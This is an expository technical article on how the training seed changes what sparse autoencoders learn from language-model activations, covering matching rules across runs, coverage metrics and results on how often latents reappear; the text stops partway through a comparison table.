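# How sparse autoencoder latents vary with the training seed, and what this does to concept coverage

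## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and what does the seed change?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, which has made SAEs a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand. Training starts from random numbers, and starting from different ones produces a partly different set of directions. Whether the set includes a given concept can therefore depend on which run a researcher examines.

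### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activations. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in this research, the vector has 768 entries. Researchers usually record this vector from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, or from the output of one feed-forward layer (an MLP).

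Most SAE work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Their example is word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen".

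A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more if they can be slightly off perpendicular. Features stored along such directions interfere, so when one is active, others look faintly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, they rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, and they produced it in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular. They note that it is unclear how far toy results carry over to real networks.

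If superposition holds in real networks, nobody can list a network's features by listing its neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and there are more features than neurons.

### The hope of a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought being able to "identify and enumerate over all features" was a promising way to get it. A complete list of features would let researchers make statements of the form "no feature does such and such". Elhage and colleagues expected the useful statements to be subtler, because a model that represents the world must also represent unsavoury behaviour. For example, researchers might show that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits. Enumeration might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

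In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the goal as being able to claim that "a model will never lie", by enumerating over a complete set of features, but called the idea vague and highly speculative. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) later found features for lying, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies is different from telling them.

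The training seed is a problem for ruling features out, because that requires a complete list of features, while finding a feature takes only one successful search. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the hope of getting such a list seems to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can uncover it.

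### The equations

Let $x \in \mathbb{R}^n$ be an activation vector and $m$ the number of latents, usually much larger than $n$. An SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row $e_i$ per latent. Each row gives a score for how strongly the input points along it, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The result is a vector $z \in \mathbb{R}^m$ of nonnegative latent activations. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column $d_i$ per latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these columns, each weighted by $z_i$, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder row $e_i$ and its bias therefore determine when a latent fires, and the decoder column $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of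 latents is called the dictionary. Many papers use "feature" for the latent itself. Paulo and Belrose use it only for the concept that a latent may represent, which is safer when asking whether a latent represents anything stable.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The squared error measures the quality of the reconstruction, $S$ penalises codes with many or large activations, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an optional term for latents that have stopped firing. No term mentions concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, make the point that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, while recovering some specified structure is a separate endpoint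 that needs its own test.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The variants differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$.

A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and uses the L1 penalty $S(z) = \sum_i z_i$. The penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their number, so it pushes them below the values that would reconstruct best. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, halving the encoder weights and doubling the decoder weights lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Fixing every decoder direction at length one prevents this rescaling.

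A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, because $k$ fixes the number of active latents directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that TopK SAEs reconstruct better than ReLU SAEs at equal sparsity.

BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch. It keeps the $B \times k$ largest scores from $B$ inputs, so some inputs get more latents than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) saw anything from one active latent to more than 80 on a single input. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in the batch.

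A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, keeps scores above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its penalty counts the active latents (the L0 norm), regardless of their size. Because this count changes in jumps, it provides no gradient for training the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient that is non-zero only close to the threshold.

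### Width, dead latents and explained variance

The width of the dictionary, $m$, varies widely between studies. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Some latents stop firing during training and never resume. These dead latents count toward a dictionary's width but detect no concepts, so nominal width can mislead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that count, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary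 loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

Explained variance is the usual measure of reconstruction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0 and a perfect one 1. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, and the main GPT-2 set-up of Gerasimov and colleagues, with $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents, about 89%.

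A high reconstruction score does not guarantee that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that uses a single latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the input space, but the latents would have no structure worth studying.

### Coverage and the presence rule

Since nobody has the true list of a language model's features, researchers check dictionaries against shorter lists they write themselves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) does this for models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where concepts such as "there is a knight on f3" are easy to state exactly. Twelve kinds of chess piece on 64 squares give 768 such concepts, and the board position determines which of them are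 true at each token.

They treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector, which says yes when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of the largest value it ever takes. Precision is the share of its yeses that are right, recall the share of the concept's occurrences that it catches, and the F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

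A latent that catches 90% of the occurrences and is right 60% of the time when it fires scores 0.72. The fraction $t$ can matter a good deal. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. Raising $t$ makes this latent a more precise detector of the Golden Gate Bridge.

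Karvonen and colleagues take the best latent's F1 for each concept and define coverage as the average of these scores over the list. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still uses this metric, applying it to a model of Othello with 192 board properties and one value of $t$ for all of them. But enumeration requires knowing which concepts have a good detector, and an average doesn't show this. Coverage is 0.7 if ten concepts each have a best F1 of 0.7, and also if seven have a best F1 of 1 and three have a best F1 of 0.

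From here on, coverage therefore means a count. For a fixed list $G$ of concepts and a dictionary $D$,

$$C(D) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_i F_1(i, g) \ge \tau\right],$$

which is the share of listed concepts for which at least one latent reaches an F1 score of $\tau$. The condition in brackets is the presence rule. The list, the labelled test data, the fraction $t$ and the cut-off $\tau$ all stay the same from run to run, so that a change in coverage can only come from the dictionary. A count has its own weakness, which is that a concept whose best F1 slips from 0.81 to 0.79 disappears altogether under a cut-off of 0.8.

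Other presence rules sometimes give different answers. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled classification tasks and fitted a one-variable logistic regression to every latent, recording the lowest prediction loss for each task. Karvonen and colleagues also measure how well all latents with a precision of at least 0.95 reconstruct the board together. A concept split across several latents can pass that pooled test but fail the single-latent rule. So "absent" means that no single latent in the dictionary detects the concept well enough, though the network may still represent it. Any such list of concepts also reflects what its makers expected to find, as both groups acknowledge.

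### What the seed changes

The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. SAE training can use that generator to set the initial weights of the encoder and decoder, and to shuffle the data, which determines the activation vectors in each batch. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, stress the need to separate the two, since the initial weights fix the starting point of the optimisation and the order of the batches affects its path from there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also lists optimiser stochasticity, but most of that is the effect of batch order.

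Studies that report results "across seeds" have varied different things.

| Study | Initial weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | varied | fixed |
| *Position* (2025), which argues for consistency across runs as a research priority | varied | fixed |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | varied | fixed |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) | varied | varied, along with the choice of samples |
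| Fel and colleagues on archetypal SAEs, as Brzozowski and Chung classify them | decoder fixed, encoder varied | varied |

A figure for agreement between runs means little unless we know which kind of randomness changed. Archetypal SAEs, in the last row, build their decoder directions from cluster centres of the data, so two runs that share those centres begin with identical decoders, and some of their agreement after training was there at the start. Runs can also share an initialisation by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, was initialised with the same seed. They suspect that this partly explains another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

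One difference between runs is harmless. Take a trained SAE, shuffle the rows of its encoder and shuffle the columns of its decoder in the same way. With a permutation matrix $P$, the new weights are $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$. All four activation functions treat the latents alike (in the JumpReLU case the thresholds move along with their latents), so the code becomes $Pz$, and the reconstruction is

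$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pz + b_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat{x},$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The shuffled SAE computes the same function with the same latents under new numbers. There are $m!$ such orderings, all with the same loss, and nothing in training favours one over another.

Latent 66 in one run therefore has no special relation to latent 66 in the next. In two of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, latent 1817 of the first and latent 66 of the second both fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often", and their weights point in almost the same direction. Comparing the weight matrices entry by entry would miss this similarity, so researchers have to match latents between two dictionaries before they can measure how much the dictionaries share.

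Coverage can be compared between two runs without matching their latents, because it takes the best score over all latents, which doesn't depend on their order. If coverage differs, the latents themselves differ. It is well established that latents differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B reappeared under a second seed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports ten seeds for each configuration on synthetic data, where the concepts are known exactly. It finds that the seed can substantially affect how well even the best single latent detects a concept, as measured by F1, although the overall trends across configurations hold.

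## When do latents from two training runs count as the same?

The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B depends on their rule for deciding that two latents are the same. Several such rules are in use, and nearly all of them start from the cosine between decoder directions. For latent $i$ of dictionary $A$ and latent $j$ of dictionary $B$, it is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i^{A}\cdot d_j^{B}}{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert\,\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert}.$$

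The cosine is 1 if the two latents add the same direction to the reconstruction, 0 if their directions are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Comparing two dictionaries with $m$ latents each gives an $m \times m$ table of cosines, and the rules differ in how they use it to pair latents.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

Maximum-cosine matching pairs each latent in $A$ with the latent in $B$ that has the highest cosine similarity to it. If that similarity reaches a cut-off, usually 0.7, the latent in $A$ counts as shared. Several latents in $A$ can be paired with the same latent in $B$.

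Hungarian matching pairs every latent in $A$ with a different latent in $B$, so no two latents in $A$ share a match. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best assignment, to choose the pairing with the highest total cosine. The cut-off then applies to each pair.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose each dictionary has two latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
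|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A1 and A2 both have B1 as their nearest neighbour, with cosines above 0.7, so maximum-cosine matching counts both as shared. Hungarian matching picks the pairing with the higher total cosine. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 1.2, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.0, so it picks the first. Only A1 then counts as shared, because the cosine between A2 and B2 is 0.3.

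The result of maximum-cosine matching also depends on which run one starts from. Starting from $B$, B1 has a close neighbour in A1, but B2's nearest neighbour is A2, with a cosine of only 0.3. Only half of $B$ therefore reappears in $A$, even though all of $A$ reappears in $B$. One remedy is to average over both directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for crosscoders, which are relatives of the SAE, using all six ordered pairs of three runs.

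On real dictionaries, the two rules rarely give different results. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared latents hardly changed when they replaced Hungarian matching with maximum cosine. The latents that scored higher under maximum cosine were ones like A2, whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, of the latents matched under at least one rule, 97.8% were matched under both.

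The choice between Hungarian matching and maximum cosine can therefore rest on convenience. Hungarian matching pairs the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. For dictionaries of 65,536 latents, one comparison can take a few hours on an ordinary processor. Maximum cosine needs much less computation and gives a separate result for each latent, which helps when comparing dozens of runs.

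### Requiring the encoders to agree

Two latents with the same decoder direction can still fire on different inputs if their encoder rows differ. Paulo and Belrose initialise the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out aligned but can diverge during training.

To be conservative, they run Hungarian matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. Latents $i$ and $j$ count as shared only if both matchings pair them and both cosines exceed 0.7. In their main pair of dictionaries, trained on Pythia 160M (a small open language model) with different initial weights and the same data order, the encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. Where the two matchings disagreed about a latent's partner, both cosines were usually low, so requiring the matchings to agree mostly removes poor matches.

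### The 0.7 cut-off

Cosine similarities between matched latents fall into two clusters, which Paulo and Belrose call hits and misses. Hits tend to fire in similar contexts and get similar explanations, while misses are usually unrelated in meaning. A cut-off between two clusters is easier to justify than one that splits a single broad peak.

The clusters are not cleanly separated, though. Latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, barely above the cut-off, which suggests that a fair number of them fall below it. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, in every type of SAE they tested, more latents failed to reappear. The ranking of the SAE types stayed the same, so comparisons between types at one cut-off are more reliable than the percentages.

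A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and the part of one unit vector that lies along the other accounts for only $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of its squared length. At this threshold, a latent can have a counterpart in every other run even though the counterparts don't match one another. For example, if a latent in run A has a cosine of 0.7 with one latent in run B and one in run C, and these two lie on opposite sides of it in the same plane, their cosine with each other is $2 \times 0.49 - 1 = -0.02$.

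### Average scores for whole dictionaries

Instead of counting shared latents, some studies report the mean maximum cosine, which is the average of each latent's cosine with its nearest neighbour in the other run. Brzozowski and Chung trace this measure to a 2022 report by Sharkey and colleagues, the first public report on SAEs for interpretability.

*Position* proposes an average under Hungarian matching, called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

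$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|c_{i\,\pi(i)}\right|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the example above, PW-MCC is $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$. The mean maximum cosine is 0.85 starting from $A$ and 0.6 starting from $B$.

PW-MCC is an average, so the same value can correspond to different numbers of shared latents. For example, PW-MCC is 0.8 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8, so that all latents pass the 0.7 cut-off, but also if two thirds of the pairs match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of 0.4, so that a third of the latents fail.

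The absolute value in the formula makes latents with opposite directions count as equivalent. They aren't equivalent in the SAEs considered here, because latent activations are never negative, so the two latents push the reconstruction in opposite directions. Counts of shared latents usually keep the sign.

A low PW-MCC does not show that the dictionaries are missing anything. Song, Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data built from 80 known directions for the later conference version of the same paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The dictionaries scored 0.95 when matched against the known directions but only 0.77 when matched against one another. The paper attributes the gap to spare capacity, because when there are more latents than directions, several latents can fit one direction about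 equally well, and different runs settle on different ones. The two averages also cover different latents, since the 0.95 includes only the 80 latents paired with a true direction and the 0.77 includes all 160.

These scores also depend on which latents they include. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean maximum cosine, the share of latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. It treats a latent as alive only if its own encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine above 0.1. This filters out latents whose weights have collapsed, which would otherwise count as failures to match.

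### Reappearance probability

Comparing two runs shows whether a latent has a counterpart in one other dictionary. With more runs, one can estimate how often it has one. Gerasimov and colleagues train $N+1$ SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights, and choose one of them as the anchor. For each latent $i$ in the anchor, they count the other runs that contain a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7:

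$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right].$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ in run $k$. The result estimates the reappearance probability $p_i$, the chance that a newly trained dictionary contains a counterpart of latent $i$.

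They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, and leave the rest unclassified. Their main set-up has 96 TopK SAEs, so a stable anchor latent has a counterpart in at least 91 of the other 95 runs, and an unstable one in at most 4.

Assigning these labels requires many runs. With only eight further runs, a latent would have to reappear in all eight to count as stable, and a latent with a true probability of 0.7 of reappearing in any one run would do so about 6% of the time ($0.7^8 \approx 0.06$).

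The probability also depends on the training recipe, and can change with the width, the type of SAE or the cut-off. It is defined only for latents that the anchor run learned, so if that run missed a concept, its reappearance probabilities don't measure how often other runs find the concept.

### How similar would unrelated dictionaries look?

Some similarity arises by chance. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A latent's nearest neighbour is the best of $m$ candidates, and for random directions its cosine is roughly

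$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

For GPT-2 small, with $n = 768$ dimensions and $m = 16{,}384$ latents, the largest cosine expected between a given direction and $m$ random ones is about 0.16. A cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions would practically never reach it.

Chance accounts for more of the measured similarity in smaller models. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculates the random baseline more precisely, to within 0.03% of measured values. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, TopK dictionaries from different runs reached a mean maximum cosine of 0.73. This was 2.44 times the random baseline, so the baseline was about 0.30. The same cosine in GPT-2 small would be roughly five times the baseline.

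*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each score with its own random baseline. The baselines differ because Hungarian matching can use each latent only once, so random dictionaries score lower on average under it than under maximum cosine. The comparison is especially useful early in training. The paper describes runs in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

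However, being more similar than random directions is only weak evidence that two latents match, because two dictionaries trained on the same activations have more in common than two random ones. Even Paulo and Belrose's poorly matched latents, for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed, had an average cosine similarity of 0.33, about twice what random directions would give. The mean of the activations may be one source of this similarity.

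Activations in a language model's residual stream are usually not centred on zero, so directions that contain the mean activation $\mu$ point partly the same way, whatever else they represent. Brzozowski and Chung measured the average cosine between k-means centroids, the centres of clusters in the data. Subtracting the mean from the activations reduced it from 0.362 to 0.002 for layer 6 of Pythia 160M, and from 0.298 to −0.001 for DINOv2, a vision model.

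A simplified calculation shows what this does to the cut-off. Suppose two directions each consist of $\mu$ plus a part of their own that is perpendicular to $\mu$, with both of these parts equally long. If the shared mean alone produces a cosine of 0.362, and the two remaining parts have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the full cosine is

$$0.362 + 0.638\,\rho.$$

This reaches 0.7 when $\rho$ is 0.53. The mean makes the test considerably easier to pass, though it isn't enough on its own to make unrelated directions match.

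The bias is strongest for methods that keep decoder directions near the data mean, such as archetypal SAEs, which build them from centroids. An ordinary SAE can store the mean in its decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, so its latents need not contain it. We therefore can't conclude from the centroid figures that published overlaps for ordinary SAEs are too high by 0.36. Subtracting the mean from the data before training removes any doubt about whether it inflates the overlap.

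Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAE training would produce matching latents on any transformer activations. They trained SAEs with the same settings on a GPT-2 with random weights and compared them with SAEs for the trained model. Over a wide range of cut-offs, the trained model gave a large group of stable latents. For the random model, this group collapsed and unstable latents dominated. Agreement between runs therefore depends on something the language model has learned, not only on the architecture and the SAE recipe.

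Automatic explanations did not separate the two cases nearly as well. One language model describes what a latent responds to, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Latents from the random GPT-2 could also score highly. In SAEs for trained models, latents that reappear in more runs tend to have better-scoring explanations, but a high score alone doesn't show that another run would find the latent.

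### Latents with the same direction can fire differently

Coverage depends on when a latent fires, because the presence rule compares its firing with labelled examples. Decoder cosines measure this only indirectly.

Broadly, matched latents with higher cosine similarity tend to have more similar explanations. Song and colleagues generated explanations for matched latents from two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair of explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those in the lowest group, below about 0.11, averaged 1.7. Each average comes from 20 sampled pairs. The top group contains 83% of all pairs and extends well below 0.7, so these ratings can't show whether 0.7 is the right cut-off.

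In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measure direction and firing separately. They match latents by decoder cosine, then correlate the activations of each matched pair. They call this correlation MCC (mean coefficient correlation), but the MCC in PW-MCC is an average of decoder cosines. In synthetic data with 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.983, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. When they kept the decoder fixed and calculated the best activations for each input directly, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the error came from the encoder.

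Researchers often interpret a latent by looking at the tokens where it fires most strongly. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six TopK SAEs from the same initial weights, changing one training choice in each, such as the learning rate or the data order. Latents with the same index therefore started out identical. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, a latent's top token was the same in any two of the SAEs only 13.9% of the time. Tokens picked at random from those where the latent fires would match 3.5% of the time. Across two released dictionaries for the same model, many pairs of latents with nearly identical decoder directions also had different top tokens.

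Latents can count as the same even if their top tokens differ. Noël also switched latents off and measured the effect on the model's predictions, and found that much of the apparent disagreement between SAEs came from measuring them on different tokens. When the measurements used each SAE's own top tokens, 7.6% of the variance came from latents having different effects in different SAEs. When they used the same tokens for all six SAEs, this share was indistinguishable from zero. For Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

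The encoder can also fail completely even when the decoders match closely. *Features of SAEs are universal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports mean maximum cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between SAEs for Pythia models trained from different seeds. It also describes a "catastrophic encoder failure" when one model's SAE processes the other model's activations. The language model's seed also changes here, which is a much larger change than retraining an SAE on the same activations.

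### Do matched latents have the same effect?

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Li ablates a latent by subtracting everything it adds to the activations, then runs the remaining layers of the model. Li repeats this with the latent's Hungarian match from another run and compares the two changes in the model's output.

Write $\delta$ for the change caused by ablating the original latent and $\delta'$ for the change caused by ablating its match. The output error is

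$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over the same set of held-out images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match whose ablation changes the output in exactly the right direction but by half the right amount just passes.

Li used the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs, with the seed determining both the initial weights and the data order. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched them with latents in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting. A match counts as strong if its decoder and encoder cosines both exceed 0.7, a rule close to Paulo and Belrose's.

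| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but between 11% and 41% of strong matches failed. For this purpose, then, the 0.7 rule is close to necessary but not sufficient.

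Passing by chance is very unlikely. When Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but gave each latent another latent's encoder row and bias. The decoder cosines were then exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

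The reason so many strong matches fail is easiest to see at the layer where the ablation takes place. There the error between the two latents' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ now stands for the cosine between the two latents' activations over all image tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the match's activations relative to the original's. Even with the most favourable $r$, the error can't fall below $1 - c^2\rho^2$. For a pair with $c = 0.7$ that fires in perfect proportion ($\rho = 1$), this minimum is 0.51, twice the permitted error. To get down to 0.25, $c\rho$ has to be at least 0.87. When Li fitted cosine cut-offs to predict which pairs pass, using a separate setting, the decoder cut-off came out at 0.96 and the encoder cut-off at 0.71.

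Those two cut-offs mispredicted 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Using the error at the edited layer instead, with the same limit of 0.25, reduced this to 23 to 34. Li added this check after seeing the main results, but it also did better on new images and on a new sample of latents. It is also faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the remaining layers.

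A latent might also fail because the other SAE has split its function among several latents. Li tested this by replacing the single match with a weighted combination of latents from the second SAE. Splitting explains few of the failures here, since the change raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the setting with the most passes. Among weak matches, at most 11 pairs passed in any setting.

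The percentages depend on the error limit. With a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the share of passing pairs in the lowest setting falls from 12% to 7.5%, and with 0.5 it rises to 16.3%. The test covers only ReLU SAEs on vision models, each trained on 4,000 images, so the figures may not hold for language models or TopK SAEs.

The ablation test is also stricter than coverage requires. A latent can detect a concept reliably even if removing it changes the output by a different amount than removing its match. To check whether matched latents detect the same kind of object, Li named each latent after the object category that accounted for at least half of its activation. More than nine in ten latents got no name, so Li draws no conclusion. When both latents in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed the ablation test and in 29 of the 30 that failed it.

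## How much of a dictionary reappears under another seed?

Paulo and Belrose's main comparison is between two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each. Both were trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens. Under the strict rule, which tests encoders as well as decoders, 42% of the latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

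EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, reported in an earlier blog post that 53% of latents reappeared for Pythia. The conference paper's figure of 42% supersedes this. In the post, EleutherAI also tried a looser rule that only required the two matchings to pick the same partner, however low the cosines. Even under this rule, more than 30% of latents in a dictionary of 131,000 had no counterpart.

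### Nine runs

A latent with no counterpart in a second run may still appear in a third. To measure this, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia with the same data order but new initial weights. They matched latents across all 36 pairs of the nine SAEs, then counted the latents in each run that had no counterpart in any of the others, averaging over all choices of runs. The share of latents unique to one run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine.

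This decline is much slower than it would be if all latents were equally likely to reappear. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each other run, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would remain unmatched after eight further runs. So the 42% averages over some latents that reappear in many runs and others that almost never do. With 35% of each dictionary unmatched, the nine runs together contain about 103,000 latents found in only one run, over three times the width of a single dictionary.

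A power law with an offset describes the decline best:

$$u(r) \approx a\,r^{-b} + c,$$

where $u(r)$ is the share of latents unique to one of $r$ runs, and $c$ is the share that would stay unique however many runs one added. The offset improved the fit significantly, which suggests that some latents never find a counterpart. But nine runs can't distinguish "never" from "rarely". A latent with a 2% chance of reappearing in any one run has an 85% chance of missing all eight others, so a group of such latents would look like a permanent offset over this range and disappear over several hundred runs.

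### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues can tell rare latents from common ones much better because they compare each anchor with 95 other runs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents each on 1 billion tokens from the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because it is also the expected share of latents with a counterpart in one other run.

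The gap could arise because the GPT-2 figure is based on matching decoder directions alone, or because the GPT-2 dictionaries are half as wide and come from a different model. Using the residual stream instead of an MLP probably doesn't explain it, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in GPT-2's residual stream than in its MLPs.

The mean again does not show that the latents fall mostly into two groups. Many recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The sizes of the two groups depend on the type of SAE. The table below compares types at the same layer and width. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

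| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
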